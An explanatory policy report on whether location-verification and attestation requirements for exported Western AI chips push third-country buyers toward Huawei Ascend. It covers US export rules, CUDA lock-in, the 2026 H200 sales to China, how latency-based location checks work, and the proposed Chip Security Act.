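# Western AI chips with location and attestation features versus Huawei Ascend in third-country markets

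## The chips, the buyers and the rules on exporting to them

A government that wants its own AI computing centre in 2026 has two main chip suppliers to choose from. One is Nvidia, the American company that leads the market. Depending on the country, the seller may need a US export licence, and the chips may have to report their location. The other is the Chinese company Huawei, which makes the Ascend family of AI chips. Huawei does not seek a US licence before shipping, and Ascend chips have no American location check, but US officials warned in May 2025 that using them carries legal risks.

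Chipmakers and others conclude from this choice that restrictions on Western chips lead customers to buy from Huawei instead. How far that is true in third countries (those other than the United States and China that buy their AI chips from abroad) depends a good deal on the restriction and the buyer.

### The chips and their makers

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train and run AI models. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Many accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developed from chips made for video game graphics. Large buyers order racks of accelerators already wired together, and a big data centre holds tens of thousands of the chips.

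American regulators rate these chips by "total processing performance", or TPP, which is the chip's advertised speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, calculate it for Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is still the usual unit for measuring AI computing power. The H100's advertised speed is 1,978.9 on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,831, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest controls begin. Regulators also use TPP per square millimetre of chip, to cover smaller chips that have high performance for their size.

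Nvidia, AMD and Intel design accelerators for sale, while Google and Amazon design their own mainly for their own data centres. These chips are Western mainly in design, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. American export law still applies to them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, which every advanced chip factory uses.

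Huawei depends on Chinese factories because of the same rule. In 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need special permission to receive American goods. In 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designs, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines.

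Washington has since tried to close loopholes. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required contract chipmakers to run new checks on their customers. A factory handling certain advanced chips for a designer without approved or authorised status must presume that they are controlled data-centre chips until it can show otherwise, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Huawei front company ordering from a foreign factory would have to overcome that presumption. Huawei's supply of Ascend chips therefore depends on what Chinese factories can produce.

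### How the rules reached third countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. An export licence is its permission to send a controlled item to a given country or customer. Exports that require a licence can still be approved, and the outcome depends a good deal on the default officials apply when reviewing an application: a presumption of approval, case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. BIS can change the default without changing the licence requirement. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China.

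The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, were aimed at China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to about 40 other countries, effective 17 November 2023. Some of these were already under an American arms embargo. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* lists 22 that were not, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Egypt, Vietnam, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. BIS would approve licences for these 22 by default. It said it extended the requirement because of reports that "countries of concern" had used third countries to divert or get access to restricted items. It also said that licensing would let it see where chips went.

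The 2023 rule also requires a licence for exports to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company takes delivery. BIS added this provision to stop Chinese firms from buying through foreign subsidiaries. The presumption of approval does not apply to these companies.

The same document includes an early form of the market-share argument, in a comment on the 2022 controls. A member of Congress had passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. The warning concerned basic American products more than AI chips. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage, and that it meant to keep its own as focused as possible.

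In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen allies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, kept almost free access. China and the other arms-embargoed countries remained barred. All other countries, from Switzerland and India to Yemen, were placed in a middle tier with a national cap. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS would presume approval until a country had used up its allocation and refuse applications after that.

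The cap was a total of 49,901 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, through the end of 2027. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security could double it. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that the basic allocation would cost roughly $1.25 billion. Because the cap counted performance, it allowed fewer chips as chips improved. It would have covered about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300, a model then due within the year. Patel and colleagues pointed out that a single cloud company could use up a country's whole share by building one cluster of that size.

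Buyers could obtain chips beyond the cap in two ways. Any one customer could buy up to 1,699 H100 equivalents a year without a licence if BIS was notified, and a company that passed a security review could install up to about 320,000 in one country by the end of 2027. As CSIS noted, Gulf and Central Asian customers had needed a licence for even a single controlled chip since 2023, so the rule would have loosened controls on them by letting them buy a small number without one. Malaysia, which had faced no such requirement and had many data centres on the way, stood to lose most.

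On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the rule. It cited harm to American innovation, the burden on companies, and damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had "downgraded" to second-tier status. BIS did not list fear of losing markets to Huawei among its reasons, though supporters of the market-share argument sometimes cite the decision as proof that Washington had that fear. The announcement mentions Huawei only in the warning about using Ascend chips. Some people certainly did fear losing markets to Huawei, and Patel and colleagues had already called that fear mistaken in January.

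The rule was not repealed when enforcement paused, and for eighteen months exporters were unsure which requirements still applied. Some took the pause as a general loosening. On 31 May 2026 BIS clarified that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad had been in force throughout, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*.

The remaining confusion over the rules ended on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. (It uses "super intelligence" where older rules use "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.) The new rule removed the Diffusion Rule and restored the 2023 country list. It also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS judged that they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".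 Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt in those five countries if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

For a buyer with no Chinese parent, the position has moved like this:

| Buyer's country | 2023 rule | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
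| Japan, United Kingdom | No licence | No cap | No licence |
| India | No licence | National cap | No licence |
| Saudi Arabia, UAE, Egypt, Vietnam | Licence, approval presumed | National cap | Licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | No licence | National cap | Licence, unless the buyer is American |

### Refusals, delays and technical checks

The word "restrictions" covers three different things, which would push a buyer towards Huawei to very different degrees, but people who argue about these rules tend not to distinguish them.

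The bluntest export control is to refuse a sale or cap the quantity. A buyer who has reached the cap cannot lawfully buy more Western chips, so a Huawei system only has to be better than nothing. If the market-share argument holds for any export control, it should hold for this one.

Licensing can also delay a sale that officials eventually approve. The buyer often does not know how long the delay will last, and meanwhile pays every month for a finished building and a power contract. Huawei can then compete by delivering sooner, but only if it has chips available. Delays grow with the number of offices that must agree. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company seeking the larger allowance would have needed approval from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments.

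The remaining option is to sell the chips with technical checks attached. Two steps in this direction are Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software for data-centre operators, and the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to require location verification on exported AI chips. The buyer can still get and use the chips, but gives up some privacy and perhaps some sense of independence. The checks may also help the buyer, because BIS justifies its controls on third countries mainly by the risk that chips will be moved on to China. Good evidence that chips have not been moved would weaken the case for refusing or delaying the next order.

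Third-country buyers have so far dealt mostly with licensing, and treating it as the same thing as checks built into chips distorts the evidence. The Diffusion Rule did attach conditions to large sales, 19 of them by Patel and colleagues' count, including reports on installed chips, security in transit and staff vetting. But these were duties on companies. Foreign governments' anger at the rule was mostly about caps and second-tier status, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a chip that signs a message to prove its location. The November 2026 rule is no better as evidence, since none of the four main changes Morrison Foerster list in it is a check built into the chip.

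### Three kinds of buyer

Some states buy chips for sovereign AI projects, which are state-backed computing systems meant to keep data and control inside the country. These buyers care who owns the machines as well as where they are. American rules have repeatedly favoured American owners. Patel and colleagues interpret the Diffusion Rule as favouring Google, Microsoft and Amazon at the expense of foreign providers, and the exemption in the November 2026 rule also favours American companies. An American cloud company can now fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, whereas a supplier to the Malaysian government needs one. The chips are in the country in both cases, but a ministry that wanted them under its own control may not consider the two arrangements equivalent. A state can also decide to pay for a slower system for political reasons.

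Commercial clouds have less freedom to do that. They include the large American providers and the neoclouds, companies that buy AI chips mainly to rent out computing power. They locate where power is cheap and incentives are generous, and they must offer chips that tenants want to rent. Since most AI software outside China runs on Nvidia hardware, a cloud that bought Ascend chips would need to find customers willing to adapt their programs. If licensing were delayed, such a company might well take its project to another country before turning to Huawei.

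Chinese firms also use data centres abroad. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, to be leasing 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Since 2023, a Chinese company has needed a licence to take delivery of controlled chips abroad, but the advice on renting time on someone else's chips was different. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network did not count as an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

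The November 2026 rule narrows that opening sharply. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H100s, which is very few for a modern data centre, and operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work across linked sites. Centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, which may matter a good deal to a company like ByteDance. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable".

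These data centres make it harder to count the customers lost to Huawei. Suppose a Malaysian operator can no longer get Nvidia chips for a Chinese tenant. If the tenant moves its computing to China and uses Ascend there, Huawei gains business but no third country has switched. If the operator installs Ascend chips in Malaysia to keep the tenant, they will count as a Huawei export to Southeast Asia, even though the demand is Chinese.

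## The argument that restricting Western chips gives customers to Huawei

People usually put the market-share argument in a sentence or two, but it rests on six premises.

1. The restriction makes Western chips worse for the buyer: scarcer, later, dearer or more intrusive.
2. Huawei can supply a usable substitute, in the quantity the buyer needs and roughly when the buyer needs it.
3. The buyer can use that substitute without prohibitive risk.
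4. Enough buyers then switch.
5. The lost sales compound, because programmers get used to Huawei's software and Huawei earns research money that its Western rivals would otherwise have earned.
6. The loss outweighs whatever the restriction achieves.

A purchase of Huawei chips counts as switching only if the restriction caused it. If a government would have bought Ascend chips anyway because they are cheap, its purchase is not evidence for the argument.

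Buyers might also not switch to Huawei even where the first three premises hold. They can wait for a licence, make do with fewer chips, or rent computing power from an American cloud company. CSIS suggested in its critique of the Diffusion Rule that middle-tier countries might also pool their resources to build modest chips of their own, good enough for ordinary industrial uses, perhaps on RISC-V, an open standard for chip design. CSIS admitted that most RISC-V work on AI was at an early stage. But if these countries succeeded, Nvidia would lose those customers without Huawei gaining them.

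Lost sales hurt Nvidia's shareholders even if they don't lead to further losses. Washington has much less reason to worry about a few data centres in Central Asia unless those sales lead to something bigger, so the argument depends heavily on the fifth premise.

### Who makes the argument, and against which restrictions

Nvidia has been the argument's most persistent advocate. In January 2025 Ned Finkle, the company's vice president of government affairs, attacked the Diffusion Rule in *NVIDIA's Statement on the Biden Administration's Misguided 'AI Diffusion' Rule* (2025). Finkle wrote that the rule "threatens to squander America's hard-won technological advantage" and would do nothing for security, partly because it covered technology already on sale in gaming PCs. He objected to limits on sales and mentioned neither Huawei nor location checks, although his objection to "bureaucratic control"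 over how chips are designed would presumably extend to checks built into them. The statement asserts that the restriction is harmful and that America will lose its lead, but it leaves out the necessary step between them, in which a rival supplies chips instead.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been more explicit about the rival. On an earnings call in 2025 he complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", and said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from competition "only strengthens them abroad and weakens America's position", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).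 In written remarks to members of two House committees on 1 December 2026, he said that a ban on all chip sales to China would push the country to build its own industry, and that restrictions gave Huawei an opening to develop competitive products.

All of these are arguments against refusing sales to China. They mention third countries only as "abroad", where Chinese chipmakers would export after growing strong in a home market without American competitors. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), given to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang argued more broadly that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". That includes the Gulf and Southeast Asia, but it isn't aimed at any particular restriction. He also cited Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software as a tool to help detect and prevent smuggling, so he evidently doesn't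 think that monitoring in itself drives customers to Huawei, at least when Nvidia supplies it.

Nvidia stands to earn a great deal if officials accept the argument. Its financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to consider what people who don't sell chips have said. Barath Harithas's critique for CSIS, which was paid for out of general funds with no direct sponsor, makes a noticeably different case.

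Harithas did not think Huawei could replace Nvidia soon, because it was one to two generations behind and China would probably serve its own needs first. He warned instead of a "slow, deliberate, and accumulative drift away from U.S. control", as well-funded countries resented being kept a generation behind and started to hedge. He thought American control would last only as long as complying with the rules was less burdensome than switching, the alternatives stayed inefficient, and China's AI industry developed more slowly than Washington expected. This was an argument against caps and slow licensing. CSIS also predicted that the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule. The administration instead declined to enforce it, so nobody can check whether the rule would have caused the drift.

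CSIS, a critic with no product to sell, wanted fewer limits on chip sales but more monitoring of the chips once sold. It recommended larger allocations and a clearer route to better status. More surprisingly, it also recommended automated systems to give BIS "real-time visibility into GPU deployments" and early warning of diversion.

Very few versions of the argument address technical checks on their own. One exception is a letter from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade body. Another is *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Tang and Tran warn that "each additional layer of monitoring or conditionality" can shorten the period in which American companies have influence over China's AI industry. They are writing about China, however, and mainly mean licence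 conditions, such as a duty to screen customers. They also report that the institute's working group considered rough location signals useful to enforcement. Huang and CSIS were discussing sales limits, so anyone who quotes them against location checks is extending their argument.

### How software ties buyers to Nvidia

The premise that one lost sale leads to more depends mostly on software. Nvidia's software is CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made routines that it released in 2007 and supports only on its own chips.

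Most AI researchers don't write CUDA code directly. They use a framework such as PyTorch, in which they describe a model as a series of general operations, such as multiplying two grids of numbers and applying a function to the result. The framework then runs each operation using a routine written for the chip. On an Nvidia chip that routine comes from CUDA's libraries, and Huawei has an equivalent called CANN. In principle, a researcher could run the same program on Ascend by changing a line or two.

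Huawei's libraries may lack an operation that a customer's software needs, or have only a slow version of it. Teams that care about speed often write their own routines in CUDA, fitted closely to the way an Nvidia chip moves data in and out of memory, and someone has to rewrite those from scratch for Ascend. Large models run on hundreds or thousands of chips at once, so the code that passes data between chips needs replacing too. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so engineers have to check that the model still behaves as it did. This work is possible, but it takes skilled people, who are scarce in most of the countries concerned.

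Besides the cost of changing code, CSIS listed the costs of migrating datasets, reorganising technical operations, retraining staff and rebuilding applications. It expected these to become prohibitive over time for customers of the big American clouds. It also cited a count by the research group Epoch AI, in which only two of 263 AI models with known hardware had used Ascend chips. That count is nearly two years old and covers only documented models, so it is weak evidence of routine use inside companies, but it gives a rough idea of how far behind Huawei started.

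An installed base also tends to grow by itself. Developers write software for the chips that most of their users have. That software makes the chips more useful to new buyers, who attract more developers. If a university in Hanoi installed Ascend chips, its students would learn CANN, report faults in it, and publish code that the next Ascend customer could use for free. Huawei would gain these benefits on top of the price of the chips. The revenue matters too, because designing a chip costs about the same however many Huawei sells, and each extra sale helps pay for the next design.

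The market-share argument works best for buyers who have no CUDA code yet and would build up Huawei code after their first purchase. It is weaker for existing CUDA customers. If leaving CUDA is very expensive, few of them will do it just because a chip reports its location. Customers may leave if switching is cheap, but they can also come back, so losing them matters less.

Some third-country buyers do fit that description. The work of switching to Huawei depends more on how many programs must be converted than on how many chips are bought. A ministry that wants 3,000 chips to run one openly published language model needs one conversion, which Huawei's engineers may already have done, while a neocloud with 200 tenants might need 200 conversions. Software that runs a finished model is also usually easier to convert than software that trains a new one. A sovereign AI project should therefore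 be considerably more likely to switch than a commercial cloud.

### Scarce chips and Beijing's support for Huawei

One objection is that Nvidia sells everything it can make. If so, when BIS blocks the sale of a chip to Malaysia, Nvidia sells it to a customer in Texas for the same money, and Huawei's rivals have no less to spend on research.

American policy treats chip supply as limited, because it gives American buyers priority, which matters only if there are too few chips for everyone. Under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, BIS requires exporters to certify that their shipments will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for American customers. Huang told the Senate that America should get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country.

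The objection is stronger on revenue than on software. The chip in Texas adds to an already large pool of American CUDA programmers, while the Malaysian buyer still needs chips and may buy them from Huawei. The objection also depends on scarcity, which can end and doesn't affect every model equally. In November 2026 about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That stockpile is hard to reconcile with the idea that any chip quickly finds another buyer, though Chinese customers may already have paid for some of these chips.

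Another objection is that Beijing will back Huawei whatever America sells. China wants its own chip industry for security reasons, so it will give Huawei customers and money. Huawei's research budget and pool of programmers would then depend mainly on China, and a few sales in Egypt or Brazil would add little to either. Although CSIS criticized the Diffusion Rule, it agreed that China would pursue self-sufficiency in AI regardless of what the United States did.

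In Huang's account, American controls created the protected market in which Huawei is now growing. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and that "we were competing just fine". By the time he won permission to sell the H200, Beijing had turned to promoting domestic chips, the agency reported in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). CSIS dates the Chinese push to 2019, after American sanctions on Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company. That is three years before the first controls on AI chips, which counts against Huang's version, although the 2019 sanctions were also American.

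### What happened when the United States reopened H200 sales to China

In January 2026, BIS moved the H200, a version of the H100 with larger and faster memory, to case-by-case review. This was close to a test of the idea that selling chips to a rival keeps the rival dependent. Chinese companies would get a good chip, though not the best, and would keep writing software for CUDA.

The policy set strict conditions on H200 sales to China. Shipments could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to American customers. The chips had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone using them remotely. Even so, Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy allowed sales of just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories would make that year.

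Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then did much of the restricting itself. By February it was reportedly approving imports selectively, in some cases only if the company also bought Chinese chips under a "70:30" ratio. In July officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should prioritize Chinese processors for running them. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, about a fifth of what Washington would have allowed. Analysts quoted in The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal.

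By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November Colette Kress, who ran Nvidia for the 11 days between Huang's resignation and his reinstatement, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

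This appears to be a failure of the "sell to keep them dependent" policy. Tang and Tran had already concluded in February that the policy did not seem to be changing China's drive to replace American technology, and that the imports might meet China's needs temporarily while its factories expanded. Their conclusions held up fairly well over the following nine months.

But a decision by the Chinese state kept the H200s out, and Chinese companies clearly still wanted Nvidia chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. CUDA seems to attract their engineers as strongly as Huang says.

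The trial also can't show what would have happened if the United States had never stopped selling. Beijing knew by 2026 that Washington could cut off supply, and case-by-case licensing offers little reassurance. A third country that has watched American rules change several times since 2023 might also conclude that its supply could be cut off.

In most other respects, China is a poor guide to third countries. Beijing has a domestic chip industry to protect and enough power over Chinese companies to make them buy from it. Malaysia and Egypt have no domestic rival to Nvidia, so they have no comparable reason to turn down its chips. If Washington lets them buy, they will probably take delivery, and the failure of the H200 policy in China is no evidence that selling to them would fail. Huawei's gains under Beijing's pressure are also weak evidence that it can win customers who are free to choose.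 Buyers abroad must also compete with Chinese companies for Ascend chips.

The stakes also differ between China and third countries. An H200 sold to ByteDance in Beijing adds directly to the computing power that American controls are meant to limit, whereas one sold to a hospital network in Brazil does so only if somebody diverts it. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling powerful chips to China. Because the stakes differ, his position does not settle whether to sell them to third countries.

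### Weighing diverted chips against lost customers

The last of the six premises, that the loss outweighs the benefit, is a claim about quantities, and a small calculation helps to show what people are disagreeing about. Suppose that location checks prevent *D* units of computing power a year from reaching barred users. (A unit could be 1,000 H100s.) Suppose that the same checks cause third-country buyers to switch *S* units to Huawei, and that each switched unit does *w* times as much harm to American interests as a diverted one. The checks pay if

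*D* > *wS*.

In an invented example, *D* = 5 and *S* = 2. If a switched unit is as harmful as a diverted one (*w* = 1), the checks prevent 5 units of harm and cause 2, so they reduce harm overall. If *w* = 3, they still prevent 5 but cause 6, so they increase it. The break-even point is *w* = 2.5. Two people could agree on every fact about smuggling and sales and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about *w*.

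Supporters of checks think *D* is large. Nvidia is less dismissive of this than it used to be. Huang told the Senate he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed, a customer that press reports have linked to diversion, was doing so. But he also said he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone. How much of the smuggling a location check would catch is a separate question. The working group that Tang and Tran describe saw the check as a way to decide which chips to investigate, not as a guarantee against diversion. On that view, *D* depends on whether BIS has the staff to follow up.

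*S* is the number that most needs evidence, but it has the least. Neither Huang's statements nor the CSIS critique contains an estimate of how many buyers would switch because of a location check. CSIS's view that Huawei could not fill the gap in the short term implies a low figure even for caps, which give buyers far more reason to leave than location checks do. *S* should also be a net figure. If checks lead BIS to approve licences faster, some buyers who would have gone to Huawei because of delays will stay with Nvidia, so *S* could in principle be negative.

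Huang's case depends mainly on a high *w*. If every Ascend system sold abroad brings in programmers and helps fund better chips, a switched unit does harm for years, while a smuggled chip is obsolete in a few. CSIS's worry about drift also implies a high *w*, though for political reasons. People who think computing power inside China is the main danger will put *w* much lower, and they have a point that the market-share argument tends to leave out. While Huawei's output is limited, an Ascend chip that goes to Malaysia is one that a Chinese company can't use, so a switched customer reduces China's computing power, at least until production catches up, whereas a diverted Nvidia chip adds to it.

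Limited output also caps *S*, since buyers can't switch to chips Huawei doesn't have. If Huawei could spare only one unit a year for export in the example above, *S* could not exceed 1, and the checks would be worthwhile even at *w* = 3.

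## What location checks and attestation require of a foreign buyer

How many buyers would leave Nvidia over a location check depends partly on how much it requires of them. In principle, they would only need to install a software update, allow a connection to a few outside servers, and record which chips are in which building. Buyers may have more reason to worry about what the US government could add later, once that connection exists.

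### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation relies on a secret key, a long number that the manufacturer stores inside each chip where ordinary software can't read it. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature came from that chip but can't use the key to forge one.

To check a chip, a server sends it a random number it has never used before, called a challenge. The chip adds facts about itself, such as its model and the version of its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware). It signs the whole message with its secret key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature against the public key. Without the random number, a smuggler could record one genuine reply and replay it for years after moving the chip to Shenzhen.

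A signed reply is much better evidence than a list of serial numbers, because a dealer can't copy the key as easily as a label. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, has wanted a check like this from the start. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) describes a plan in which data centres would show that they still had their chips by answering cryptographic challenges, using technology already in the hardware.

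According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia supports attestation only on its two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This excludes the H100 and H200. The method fails if someone obtains a chip and extracts its key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by physical quirks in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

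### How timing limits where a chip can be

Proof of a chip's identity does not show where the chip is. To check that, a server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is close. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS is little help, because its signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

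Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about 200 km in optical fibre, the figures used in *AI compute governance*, an online essay on the method. The signal has to travel out and back, so the greatest possible distance between the chip and the landmark is

*distance* = *speed* × *round-trip time* ÷ 2.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a signed reply after 6 milliseconds. At 200 km per millisecond through fibre, the signal covered at most 1,200 km on the round trip, so the chip is within 600 km. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A cautious regulator might use the full speed of light, in case part of the route is by radio, but the limit would still be 900 km, which is too short for the chip to be in China.

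The chip might not be in Singapore either. A 600 km circle also takes in most of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra, and the Malaysian state of Johor is about a kilometre away across a strait. Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap. But Voltgrid News reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Central Singapore is closer than that to Johor's capital. If BIS had licensed the chip for Singapore only, a move to Johor could break the licence without showing up in the timing.

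Interference with the network can make a chip look further away but never closer. A smuggler therefore can't disguise a chip in Shenzhen by tampering with the connection, as an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner points out. But an honest operator can fail the check by accident. If traffic from a Johor data centre takes a roundabout route and the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the check can only show that the chip is within 2,500 km of the landmark, an area that includes part of southern China. The operator would have to fix the connection or show the chip's location some other way.

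A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could cheat more thoroughly by leaving a small computer near the landmark to respond in the chip's place. Extracting the key takes skill and must be done for each chip, so it is probably beyond most dealers, though perhaps not beyond a state.

### What CSET recommended

The fullest recent assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen examined timed signals, other ways of locating a device, inventory software, inspections by post or video, and in-person visits. They judged each method by whether outsiders could verify the result, how accurate it was, how well it resisted cheating, and how easily a regulator could repeat it.

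They preferred using timed signals to pick out suspicious chips and then sending inspectors to investigate. Visits give good evidence, but their cost rises with the number of sites, whereas a network of landmarks can check more chips at little extra cost. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that found fewer than five hundred landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

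CSET concluded that location verification would help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but it warned of "significant shortcomings" that had received too little attention. For example, a smuggler can keep a chip offline. The landmark then receives no reply, which gives BIS a reason to investigate but doesn't reveal where the chip went.

Even a system that only produces leads could be valuable if there is a lot of smuggling to find. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Feldgoise, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, or roughly 225,000 a year. If smuggling continued at that rate, the yearly figure would be a rough upper limit for *D*, the diversion that checks could prevent. The true value would be lower, perhaps much lower, because some smugglers would escape and BIS would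 not follow up every lead.

Location checks also don't show who is using a chip, as Voltgrid News points out. A chip could never leave Johor and still serve a customer in Beijing every day. The checks therefore help against smuggling, but not against the remote rental that BIS moved to restrict in November 2026.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has not yet made location checks or attestation compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a mechanism that can detect illegal diversion. It covers chips and computers listed under export-control codes 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

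*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes three main options for checking where chips are: inspections of data centres, company declarations, and location signals that a GPU sends when it comes online. For an inspection, the buyer has to let American-approved visitors into the building. A declaration needs only a signature, while a location signal needs a network connection and suitable firmware.

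Buyers can't yet know which technique the Commerce Department would require. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicts that location signals will be the main one, though GeoComply develops location-tracking technology and would benefit if that happened. CSET wanted BIS to let companies try different methods during a testing period and then to choose among them.

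The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 has longer deadlines than the original bill (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Commerce would have a year after enactment to require basic checks, instead of 180 days. It would have two years to assess stronger checks and up to two more years to require them, though the text now says it "may" require them instead of "shall". If the bill became law this month, the stronger checks might not arrive until the end of 2030.

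Within a year, Commerce would also have to write a rule requiring companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been illegally diverted, or when there was evidence of tampering. Companies would first have a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Commerce would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

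On 18 November 2026, negotiators were still discussing whether to include the Act in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. They expected to release the defence bill's final text in December. The Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration, so its inclusion and wording were both uncertain.

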